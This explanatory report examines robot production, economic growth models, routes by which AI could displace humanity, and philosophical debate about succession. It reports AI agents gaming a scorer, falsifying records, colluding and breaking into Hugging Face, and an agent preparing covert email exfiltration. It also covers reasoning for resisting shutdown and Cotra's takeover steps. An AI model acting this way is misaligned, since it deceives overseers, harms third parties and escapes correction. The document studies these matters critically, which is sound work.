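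Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, thinks robots are limited mainly by their control systems rather than their bodies. Factory arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but engineers had to program every motion in advance. People have used remote-controlled machines to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later began using them for surgery. This is good evidence that machines can do skilled work under human control, but weaker evidence that they could manage without people, who also chose the jobs and maintained the machines.

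### How many robots there are

Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Production had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base. They write that most of today's humanoids can't do much useful work and that buyers mainly want them for research or marketing.

Counts of humanoid robot shipments for the first half of 2026 differ, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026). The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide, while Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000. A Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese companies alone had shipped more than 30,000. The groups may define a humanoid or a shipment differently.

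Forecasts of humanoid robot shipments for the whole year also vary. Counterpoint forecasts more than 50,000, according to The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026), and Smart Analytics Global forecasts about 60,000, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000, according to Liao's *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (2026).

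| Who counted | Shipments, January–June 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide | About 60,000 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | Over 22,000 worldwide | Over 50,000 worldwide |
| Chinese industry alliance | Over 30,000 from Chinese companies | Not given |
| Morgan Stanley | Not given | 50,000 in China |

All three counts show rapid growth from the first half of 2025, when Smart Analytics Global counted 5,100 shipments. But even 60,000 robots would be only about one for every 130,000 people.

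Smart Analytics Global also says that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments, up from about half the year before. But "commercial" might include robots that dance at shop openings, so the increase may not reflect a rapid move into ordinary work. Counterpoint expects service and industrial work to overtake entertainment and research only over the next five years.

A machine economy would not have to depend on humanoids. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories also made 81,000 four-legged robots, 570,000 robotic arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025. However, most of the wheeled robots were vacuum cleaners, which would be of little use in keeping a power station running.

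### Hands, batteries and breakdowns

Dexterity is partly a hardware problem. Each hand of Tesla's current Optimus humanoid has about 50 actuators, the units that produce movement. Denain and Rivière expect that if other makers copied these hands, each robot might need three times as many precision gears as the simpler design they studied. But they add that better software often makes up for poor hardware, and that the company Physical Intelligence has done precise work with simple grippers. Binder points out that amputees have farmed and welded with two-fingered hooks. This supports his view that control matters more than fingers, because human brains were controlling the hooks.

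Reliability matters more when a robot works alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot takes one step every minute and needs help after one step in a thousand. Each robot would work for nearly 17 hours between failures, but a million of them would need help a thousand times a minute. If each rescue took five minutes, 5,000 people would have to be on duty at any moment. A company could easily pay 5,000 helpers to supervise a million robots, but without people, the robots would have to rescue one another.

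Battery life is easier to work around. A robot that runs for two hours and then charges for one can work two-thirds of the time, so three robots can cover two jobs around the clock. Machines that stay in one place can use mains power.

Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing labour that costs $30 an hour would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of nonstop work. If it worked at half a person's speed and spent a third of its time charging, it would need about 18 weeks. His calculation leaves out electricity, computing and repairs, but the robot would be cheap even at several times this cost, and buyers' main problem is finding one that can do the whole job.

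Repair is probably the hardest of these problems because breakdowns vary so much. A robot mechanic would have to find an unfamiliar fault, reach a part that may have been positioned for human fingers, and test the repair. Designers could simplify repair by building robots from modules that other robots can swap, but the robots would still have to mend the broken modules or make new ones, which requires a factory.

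### What machines would need to keep going

AI-run robots would need electricity, both for themselves and for the data centres that may direct them. Maintaining the supply would depend as much on repairs as on fuel. Without people, a coal power station would stop once it had burned its stockpile. Solar panels could last for decades, but they would be of little use to a distant factory after a storm brought down the power lines.

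Computer chips would probably be the hardest thing for robots to make without people. One company, ASML in the Netherlands, supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on thousands of other suppliers. Chip factories also need very pure chemicals and constant maintenance. A robot fleet with a large stock of chips could go years without making more, but it would eventually need replacements.

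Mining is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. Binder says it accounts for only about 1% of output, so ores could become much more expensive without greatly slowing growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, and the economy could use solar panels, batteries and nuclear power instead of burning them.

Materials and spare parts also have to reach the factories. Driverless taxis already carry passengers in some cities, but freight needs working ports, ships and loading equipment as well as self-driving vehicles. Locating suppliers close together, as Chinese robot makers already do, would shorten the journeys, but mines and ports can't be moved.

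### How soon could robots build robots?

Denain and Rivière estimated how quickly people could make robots if robots suddenly became useful and demand surged at the end of 2027. They assumed that ordinary workers and managers ran the factories. They thought production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year was clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million was plausible.

A new robot factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually more than two years in the West. The parts that most limit production are reducers, precision gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. Current world output would allow only about 500,000 humanoids a year even if robot makers bought every suitable reducer. Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10 to 30 times in a surge. They largely left out robots that build other robots, because this would begin to matter only after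 people had made many capable ones.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough note from the research group Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI systems to direct people doing physical work at first. They estimate that this would raise physical output about tenfold, as workers became twice as productive, better-run organisations tripled output, and twice as many people did manual work. Robots would then gradually replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar think robots and their factories could copy themselves about once a year, given AI that could do all human mental work and today's physical technology.

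Binder reached a similar figure using US government input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, partly because extra factories would have nobody to staff them. If machines could do every job, far more of the output could go into new machines and factories. Binder calculates that the economy would then double about once a year, or in less than two years after allowing for construction delays. If people still consumed half of the output, the economy would double every 20 months.

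The first doubling would take longer because the world starts with so few robots. In Binder's model of the transition, total production takes several years to double and electricity generation takes about four, while robot production grows from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

These two estimates are not fully independent, because both come from people interested in the effects of advanced AI, and Forethought interviewed Binder about his work. They also depend on AI that doesn't exist yet. Binder says current systems are not close to doing all human mental work, and his attempts to automate his own job have failed. He argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering require a good understanding of space and movement. He may be right, but today's AI systems are much better at programming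 than at housework.

Input-output tables can also understate the importance of cheap but essential parts, because they measure purchases by value. In 2021, carmakers had to stop some production lines because they lacked chips that cost only a few dollars, a tiny share of a car's value.

Binder argued that if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, because people freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. This is a good argument about how fast an economy with people in it can grow, but if nobody were left to do that one task and the other 19 depended on it, production would eventually stop. Rapid growth could therefore come well before machines could manage without people.

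Governments could also restrict robots, though Binder expects some country to allow them for the profits. His estimate is best read as a limit on how quickly production could grow once machines could do nearly everything, not as a forecast of when that will happen.

### How quickly a fleet could double

A simple formula shows what these growth rates require. Suppose that building one robot, along with its share of the factory, takes T robot-years of work. A robot-year is the work one robot does in a year. If a fraction f of the fleet does the building, each existing robot adds an average of f ÷ T new robots a year, and the new robots join the work. The fleet then grows like money earning compound interest:

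doubling time = T × ln 2 ÷ f

As an invented example, if building one robot takes 2 robot-years of work (T = 2) and half the fleet builds more robots (f = 0.5), the fleet doubles every (T × ln 2) / f years, or about 2.8 years. Here ln 2 is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. A million robots would become a billion after about ten doublings, or 28 years, if nothing wears out or runs short.

For a fleet to double every year with half its robots building, T would have to be about 0.72 robot-years. Assembly would take only a small part of that. Denain and Rivière estimate that factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need 40,000 to 120,000 staff, or at most about three working days of labor per robot. Nearly all the robots' work would therefore go into parts, materials, electricity and the factories themselves.

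Wear slows the growth. If one robot in eight wore out each year, the fleet in the first example would still build robots equal to 25% of its number each year, but it would lose 12.5%. Its doubling time would rise from 2.8 years to 5.5, and growing from a million to a billion would take about 55 years. The same wear would slow the fleet that doubles every year much less, lengthening its doubling time to about 15 months. This fits Binder's argument in Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* that cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy.

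If T were 2 and one robot in eight wore out each year, a quarter of the robots would have to keep building replacements just to maintain the fleet's size. If robots lasted only four years on average, half of them would have to build replacements, and the fleet in the first example would never grow.

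## How could AI systems and robots come to displace humanity?

An AI system might displace humanity by pursuing a goal its makers never intended. People might also hand over so much work, government and defence to obedient machines that they no longer controlled any of it. Or competition might favour the machines least bound by human interests. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers. The incident showed that AI systems can already cooperate on something nobody asked them to do, but it came nowhere near displacing anyone.

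### Goals that nobody intended

Developers shape an AI system's goals indirectly, by letting it attempt tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score is only a substitute for what they want. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, points out that people who reward an AI system for answers they think are true also reward it for repeating their own mistakes. Such a system may learn to give the answers its graders approve of rather than correct ones, and its developers may not notice as long as the two are the same.

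An AI system with an unintended goal is much more dangerous if it resists correction, and it could do so without having a survival instinct. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of finishing a job if it keeps running and no chance if somebody switches it off. If there is a 20% chance that somebody will, its chance of success is 0.8 × 90%, or 72%. Disabling the switch raises that to 90%, whatever the job is. Extra money and computing power would also help with almost any job. A capable system might therefore behave well under supervision, gather resources quietly, and resist only when people could no longer stop it.

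This chain could break in several places. Developers can reward a system for stopping when told to. A weak system that tried to resist would probably get caught, and its developers could then retrain it. But retraining might only teach it to hide its behaviour better.

Software could do much of this without a body. It could steal money, copy itself to other computers, and pay people to do physical work or trick them into it. But people could still cut the power to a data centre. If robots could guard the building and repair the power lines, the system would no longer depend on human helpers who might change their minds.

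### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could exploit security flaws in software. It had mistakenly made some of the tasks impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

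The agents had already found a way to cheat on their tasks, but they expected an automatic scorer to fail them unless they appeared to have found the answers properly. Most of those that joined the attack did so to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check they feared, so hundreds of agents attacked a company largely to get around an obstacle that did not exist. (When investigators write that an agent "believed" something, they are describing the reasoning it wrote down and what it did next.)

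The cooperation surprised the investigators. One agent assigned work to many others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Agents also tampered with records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsifications. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that the agents were trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

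The damage was limited. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and exposed some private data, but OpenAI said customer data and services were unaffected. OpenAI did not detect the unusual activity until 19 July, about six days after the attack ended and three days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

The investigation had important limits. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential details, although METR said it had marked any important removals. Because the transcripts were so long, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them, though they considered those agents often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also compromised OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI said this continued after 13 July, but the investigators did not examine how it happened. This compromise may have been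 more serious than what they did examine. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, said that the agents "took control of a large part of OpenAI".

Ajeya Cotra, another of the investigators, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She described how the rest might happen. Agents could establish a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, weaken its monitoring, and recruit each new model that the company trained. If the company and then governments came to depend on those models, the agents could eventually seize armed force. These are the main steps, compared with what the investigators found:

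| Step towards a takeover | July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents cooperate without permission | About 1,200 did, for less than a week |
| They hide their actions from people | Small-scale tampering, mostly aimed at an automatic scorer |
| They keep operating after people try to remove them | Outside the investigation; message board activity fell as test runs ended |
| They shape the training of later models | Not reported |
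| They control weapons or essential services | Not reported |

Cotra's "50%" is an impression, since nobody can measure how close agents are to a takeover, and the remaining steps may be far harder than those the agents completed. She expected agents to be capable of a hidden presence within about six months, but not of a takeover by then. She argues more convincingly that these agents were hardly trying to hide from people, so the next group might be harder to detect.

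On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed a smaller incident in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI suspected the behaviour was a side effect of training the agent to resist malicious instructions, but was not sure. According to SuanNi's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, an earlier METR report found that agents could secretly start limited operations of their own but could not withstand a thorough investigation.

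People can also blame AI without good evidence. After computer failures at Microsoft, the US aviation regulator and other organisations in November, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, repeated an unnamed contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible. IBTimes UK reports that the companies and officials found ordinary causes, such as a software bug and a router installation. It also quotes Dario Amodei, who warned in September that a more capable swarm could take over "the entire internet" within 6 to 12 months. Even that would not displace humanity if people could rebuild the network and keep governing themselves.

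### Handing over the work

AI systems could displace people without disobeying anyone. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of national output goes to pay workers, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of output. Governments also need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If machines could replace people in all these roles, companies and governments would have less reason to look after people.

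People could lose control to AI systems without anyone wanting that to happen, beginning with ordinary business decisions. A company that let AI systems choose its suppliers in seconds could undercut one that waited for a committee. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but not for software. Students might stop learning skills they expected machines to take over, leaving fewer people able to check the machines' work.

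People might become richer while losing influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the economy grew 20-fold while people's share of its income fell from 100% to 10%. They would have twice as much money but direct only a tenth of the spending, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. If the share fell to 2%, people would have 40% of their original income, and some might struggle to meet basic needs, which is absolute disempowerment. Even a doubled income might not buy enough food if AI companies outbid farmers for land and energy.

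Taxes and benefits could spread the profits from AI, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would move the problem to the government, because people would depend on a state that no longer needed them. They compare this state to those funded by oil, which need their citizens' taxes less and often ignore their wishes. Norway is an exception because it was already a stable democracy when it found oil. This suggests that people could establish lasting protections for themselves while they still have power, before machines take over most of the work.

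Culture might lose a similar safeguard. An ideology that destroyed its followers' society used to disappear with them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if AI systems could spread ideas among themselves, an ideology could do more harm to people and still survive.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is weak because mass unemployment could bring riots or strict laws long before machines ran the economy, and either could halt the investment that AI depends on. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, making resistance harder. That might happen in some countries, but if the change were really gradual, people who still held most of the votes would have decades to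 object.

The machines' owners might instead keep control, leaving a few rich people to rule everyone else. That would be terrible, but it would not be displacement by machines unless the owners stopped understanding or directing what their systems did.

Software could take over banks and government offices, but nurses, builders and electricians could still strike. Capable robots would remove most of these workers' bargaining power, so the handover could go much further.

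### Weapons without soldiers

Soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and an attempted coup collapsed within days. Kulveit and colleagues think that automated armies and police would weaken this check on state power, and that better surveillance would let governments stop protests before they grew.

An autonomous weapon uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a human decision. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) quotes an Amnesty International official who says there are growing reports that such systems are already in use. A drone that people send to attack a tank has no plans beyond that mission, so it is not a successor to humanity. But an AI system that took control of a large robot army's software would have armed force without having to persuade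 any soldiers. Software alone could disrupt communications or banks, but guarding a building or occupying a city requires robots or people willing to help.

Governments have made slow progress towards controlling autonomous weapons. In November 2026, they met in Geneva to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate arms. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* reports wide support for a binding agreement, but the conference decides by consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the members agreed only to spend two years developing an agreement that might or might not be binding. The Red Cross called this a missed opportunity, since 163 states had supported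 negotiations a month earlier.

### Competition among machines

Hendrycks thinks natural selection could shape AI systems much as it shapes animals. Natural selection requires that systems vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some versions spread faster than others, none of which depends on biology. AI systems already loosely meet these conditions, because companies build different models, base new ones on old ones, and copy their rivals' most successful designs.

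He expects this process to favour selfish systems, meaning those that spread at people's expense, intentionally or not. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it may earn more money and win more customers. A system will also tend to last longer if it is hard to switch off. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws heavily on this argument and concludes that AI systems could become embedded in society in ways people can't reverse.

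A small advantage can be enough:

ratio after n generations = starting ratio × (relative growth)ⁿ

Suppose 1% of AI systems are careless and 99% are careful, and the number of careless ones grows 10% faster in each generation. The starting ratio is 1 to 99, and 1.1⁴⁸ is about 97, so the two groups would be roughly equal after 48 generations. If companies replaced their models every six months, that would take 24 years. But if fines and recalls cut the growth of the careless systems by 10%, their relative growth would be 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, and their share would slowly shrink.

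The argument therefore depends on who does the selecting. People have bred animals for thousands of years, and dogs became friendlier to people than wolves are. Customers don't usually want software that lies to them, and governments can ban it. Hendrycks answers that a system needs only to appear useful to be selected, and that governments and companies afraid of falling behind may stop checking. As evidence, he says that AI developers have already replaced methods they could inspect with more powerful ones they understand less well. That shows competition can reduce transparency, but not that the resulting systems work against people.

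His definition of selfishness is also very broad. An AI system that takes over someone's job often counts as selfish, even if its owner can switch it off at any time. A market full of such systems could cause unemployment without threatening human control.

The Hugging Face attack only partly fits his argument. The agents ignored the interests of the company they attacked, but some sacrificed their own chances to help other agents. According to a comment on LessWrong's copy of METR's report, one agent judged the attack malicious and did not take part. Natural selection could act on these differences between agents only if they came from lasting features of the systems and developers kept the versions that cheated. If developers penalised cheating, selection might favour honest agents, or agents that cheated more carefully.

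Versions of AI software can multiply without bodies, though they need computers to run on. Robots would spread more slowly because somebody has to build each one, but a software update could change a whole fleet overnight. The greatest change would come if robots designed and built other robots, because people would then no longer choose which versions survived.

### Reasons for doubt

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and former head of the Allen Institute for AI, worries more about an escaped virus than about AI. A virus can already copy itself and kill people without planning or electricity, and one laboratory accident might be enough to release it. Ridley (2023) similarly complained in *Virology poses a far greater threat to the world than AI* that the world was panicking about AI while hardly discussing how to regulate high-risk virology.

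Etzioni has also argued that people would see clear warnings, such as fully self-driving cars and AI doctors, well before machines matched human intelligence, and would have time to build off-switches. But driverless taxis already carry passengers in some cities, and the agents at OpenAI caused trouble without matching people at everything. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to an earlier article of his, objected that he had used one survey of researchers to answer another without addressing the reasoning in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Etzioni's comparison is still persuasive for the next few years, because pandemics have killed millions of people and AI-run machines have displaced nobody. It is less persuasive for later centuries, because AI systems might come to govern the survivors, which a virus can't do.

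Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, doubts that language models will reach human-level intelligence. He argues that they learn mainly from text and lack even a cat's understanding of the physical world. The poor performance of most robots supports his argument, but AI systems' rapid progress in programming shows that they can become powerful in some fields without that understanding. His objection concerns present methods, and he is trying to develop better ones. If he succeeds, the danger would come later or from a different kind of system.

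LeCun adds that the desire to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, not from intelligence. He may be right, but even without that desire, a system might disable its off-switch to finish a job, and people might hand power over to AI systems.

Some critics argue that intelligence is not power, because power depends on money, allies and control of physical things. The cleverest physicists, for example, do not rule the world. Hendrycks replies that tigers and gorillas are stronger than people, yet their survival now depends on us because we are more intelligent. That comparison leaves out the thousands of years of cooperation and accumulated knowledge that gave people their advantage. A single clever machine might be as helpless as a single clever person, but an AI system can have thousands of copies that share what they learn, and the July agents organised themselves within days.

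Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that disaster is more likely to come from flawed, fairly unintelligent systems than from a rogue superintelligence. The agents that attacked Hugging Face because of a mistaken assumption about a scorer are a small example. A faulty system in charge of weapons could kill a great many people, but it would be less likely than a superintelligence to take control of the world afterwards.

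The most detailed sceptical study comes from RAND. Michael Vermeer, who led it, explained in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team began with the hypothesis that AI is not a definite extinction threat in any scenario. They asked whether an AI system could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, not whether it would try.

They concluded that even all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. Engineered diseases were a plausible threat, but the AI system would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary carbon dioxide emissions would not make the whole planet uninhabitable, though a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases could. Vermeer's team thought an AI system would need four things to succeed:

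- an objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions until it was too late
- the ability to keep going without people

Researchers judged that it would be immensely difficult, but not impossible, for AI to cause human extinction. One requirement is that AI be able to operate without people, which is a high barrier while people still have to repair the machines it runs on.

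The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that a system already in control would not need to hurry. It could order some people to kill others, as regimes have done in past genocides, and would have billions of years to finish. This is a fair criticism of a study that looked mainly for sudden attacks, but it assumes that the system has already gained control, which the sceptics doubt.

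RAND's four requirements also apply less well to displacement than to extinction. People could lose control of their future to machines that were not trying to kill them, and under gradual disempowerment the machines would not need to hide what they were doing. Control of physical systems and the ability to keep running without people would still matter, because people who could switch the machines off would keep some power over them.

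### Machines and enhanced people compared

Hendrycks says computer processors run at least a million times faster than human nerve cells, so an AI system might do 11 days' worth of thinking each second. This is misleading, because one step in a processor does far less than one thought. AI systems already program considerably faster than people, but the difference is far smaller than a million times. An enhanced person might reason better than anyone alive today, but would think with the same kind of brain and need about 20 years to grow up. A heritable trait that spread 10% faster per generation, as in the example of the careless systems, would take about 1,200 years to become as common in people as it would in AI systems after 24 years.

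An even larger difference is that a successful AI system can be copied exactly as soon as there are computers to run the copies. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for the July tests. By contrast, somebody has to raise every enhanced child, and an enhanced person's own children may inherit only part of the advantage. Robots fall between the two, because their software can be copied instantly but their bodies require factories.

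Copies of one AI system are also likely to share its faults. If training gives a model an unintended goal, thousands of agents may have that goal. The July agents readily helped others they had never met, though they did not all agree. Developers could also use different models to monitor one another. Enhanced children would grow up in many different families, and sharing a gene for intelligence would not make them follow the same plan.

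Machines still depend on people for power and repairs. Capable robots could take over that work, and machines would then no longer need people or the farmland and clean air that keep people alive. Enhanced people would always need farmland and clean air, so even a selfish enhanced elite would have a reason to keep the Earth fit for humans.

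## Would it be a loss if better beings succeeded us?

Some scientists think it would be progress if machines took humanity's place, and some philosophers would welcome descendants so enhanced that they were no longer quite human. Nobody sees deaths from plague or heat that way. Succession could be as bad as extinction if these scientists and philosophers are wrong, but if they are right, even a high chance of it is no reason to rank it above a pandemic as a threat.

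### Machines as humanity's children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that people should eventually give way to machines. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a summary of his book *Robot*, he wrote that intelligent machines would take over people's essential roles and could then quickly "displace us from existence". He was not very alarmed by this because he saw the machines as our "mind children", built in our likeness. He wrote that people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

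Moravec cared more about human culture than about human genes. In passages from his 1988 book *Mind Children*, collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, he argued that people already depend on a vast store of knowledge kept outside their genes, and that this culture could continue without human bodies once machines could maintain and improve themselves. He also saw successors partly as a defence against disease and climate change, the dangers this report compares them with. He told the writer Charles Platt in *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for Wired, that a comet, an incurable disease or a huge shift in climate may one day prove too much for people as they are now.

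He expected people to have a comfortable old age first. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he imagined everyone living on taxes paid by robot companies, while anyone who wanted to become a machine had to leave Earth. But machines in space would develop faster than those on Earth and would eventually want the planet. He told Platt that humanity would not last long after that, though the takeover would be "swift and painless".

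The comparison with children fails here, because a new generation doesn't kill its parents to get their house, and killing people painlessly would still be killing them. Moravec also said that people would have a choice, because they could decide whether to buy each new kind of robot, beginning with one that cleaned the house. But people who bought a robot cleaner wouldn't be agreeing to extinction, and people who never bought one would be displaced too. In the same interview he said that progress is "inflicted on people" much as evolution is, which describes his scenario better than choice does.

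The machines might not stay like us, either. In the 1994 essay, Moravec expected them to redesign themselves constantly, and expected that those that fell behind would probably be eaten for their materials. He thought they would remain decent because trustworthy machines would find more trading partners. This gives them a reason to treat one another fairly, but not to be kind to people who have nothing they want.

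Richard Sutton, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on machines that learn by trial and error, makes a more recent version of the case. In a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he said AI can be seen as "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and should be embraced with courage and pride. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports his view that AI continues a very old attempt to understand the human mind and so is not alien.

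Sutton argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that power will pass to AI, or to people who have used AI to augment themselves. He reasoned that no government or organisation acts for humanity as a whole, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

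Even if every step is correct, the argument shows only that succession will happen. People are right to postpone death even though it is inevitable. The last step is also about the most intelligent beings, not the best ones, so the argument would apply equally to machines that were cruel or felt nothing. The first step does not always hold, since governments have sometimes acted together, for example to ban the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

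Sutton also objects on moral grounds. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. Moravec had few qualms about this, because engineers could build robots to enjoy serving. Sutton's objection is serious if machines can suffer or have plans of their own. But people could free such machines and give them rights without giving them control of the planet.

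### Human nature as a gift

Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) defends people who enhance themselves or their children, not the replacement of people by machines. One of his main opponents was Leon Kass, who then chaired the US President's Council on Bioethics. In passages that Bostrom quotes, Kass argued that turning a man into a cockroach would dehumanise him, and that trying to turn him into more than a man might do so too. He wanted people to respect their own nature as a special gift. He predicted that if they mastered it completely, they would end up drugged, mediocre and satisfied, like "a contented cow".

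Bostrom replied that being natural does not make a trait good, since cancer, dementia and a capacity for murder are all natural. Kass had pointed to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* as a warning, but the government in the novel deliberately stunts most characters' minds rather than enhancing them. This is a good answer to the claim that enhancement must degrade people. It is less reassuring about what people would choose if they could redesign their own desires, since many might prefer easy contentment to love or ambition. Bostrom accepted that some people would choose badly, and preferred education and persuasion to a ban.

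Much of the dispute concerns dignity, which Bostrom divided into excellence of character and the right to a basic level of respect. He thought enhanced people could have both. Fukuyama had feared that ordinary people would lose their equal standing, but Bostrom observed that Western societies had extended full moral status to women and propertyless men without taking it from anyone else. He is right that respecting more people need not mean respecting others less. But when one group gains political control, another usually loses some, and displacement is a loss of control.

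Bostrom also wrote that anyone who created a being powerful enough to take over the planet would have a duty to make sure it had "humane inclinations" and no psychopathic tendencies. His paper therefore does not support accepting successors merely because they are cleverer than people.

The political philosopher Michael Sandel also described human abilities as gifts, but he worried mainly about the people who would choose them. In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), he argued that parents who design a child find it harder to accept the child they get. He also thought enhancement would weaken solidarity. Talented people have a reason to share their rewards because they did nothing to earn their talents, and they might forget this if talent came from a deliberate choice. This second argument seems weaker than the first, because a child does nothing to earn genes that somebody else chose.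 Both harms, to family life and to sympathy between rich and poor, would be serious but much less severe than the end of humanity.

### Loyalty to our own kind

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that we have reason to prefer humanity even if human nature is not especially good. In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published posthumously in 2006, he denied that anything matters from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. He thought that people's importance to one another was reason enough. If we hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, we try to rescue them without first asking what they are like.

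If Williams is right, calling AI the next step for the universe gives nobody a reason to welcome it. He tested his view by imagining visitors from space with greater abilities than ours. In the end, he said, the only question left to ask would be "Which side are you on?" (quoted in Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth*, 2011).

Racists also appeal to group loyalty. *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2016) compares two rescues from drowning. Most people would forgive a man who saved his brother instead of two strangers, but not a man who saved one stranger instead of two because of that stranger's skin colour. Loyalty to a group therefore needs some further justification, such as a valuable relationship among its members. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, adds that the rescuers in Williams's own example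 would not make the same effort for somebody in a permanent vegetative state. If so, they care about more than whether someone is human.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a gentler reason to keep humanity as it is. He thought people may rightly keep a valuable thing even if they could replace it with something better. Pugh and colleagues illustrate this with the Great Pyramid of Giza, which most people would refuse to demolish to make room for a more beautiful one. A family might keep an old dining table because of the conversations they had around it. Cohen would not want to remove all of humanity's faults, such as envy, because they help make us the particular creatures we are.

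Cohen admitted that a large enough improvement could outweigh this attachment. Pugh and colleagues add that most enhancement would improve people, not replace them, so loyalty to humanity can at most limit how far enhancement should go. The same reasoning counts much more heavily against machines, because replacing people with robots is like knocking down the pyramid, however good the new building is, while enhancing them is like restoring it.

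### Could enhanced people matter more than others?

If enhanced people had a higher moral status than everyone else, their interests would count for more in any conflict. On the threshold view of moral status that Allen Buchanan set out in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009), they could not have a higher status.

In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) replied that there may be another threshold above personhood. A language school puts students with quite different abilities in the same intermediate class, but a student who improves enough moves to the advanced one. Personhood might similarly cover everyone alive today but not beings with far greater abilities. He pointed out that many philosophers already recognise three levels of moral status, occupied by rocks, animals that can feel, and persons. He thought there was probably a fourth, for beings he called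 post-persons, because reasoning can improve without limit.

Three levels are not much evidence for a fourth. Each step between them also adds a new ability, first feeling and then moral reasoning, so having much more of an existing ability might not create another level. Agar explained that ordinary people cannot describe the fourth level because understanding it would take a post-person's mind. He acknowledged that we would be equally unable to describe it if it did not exist.

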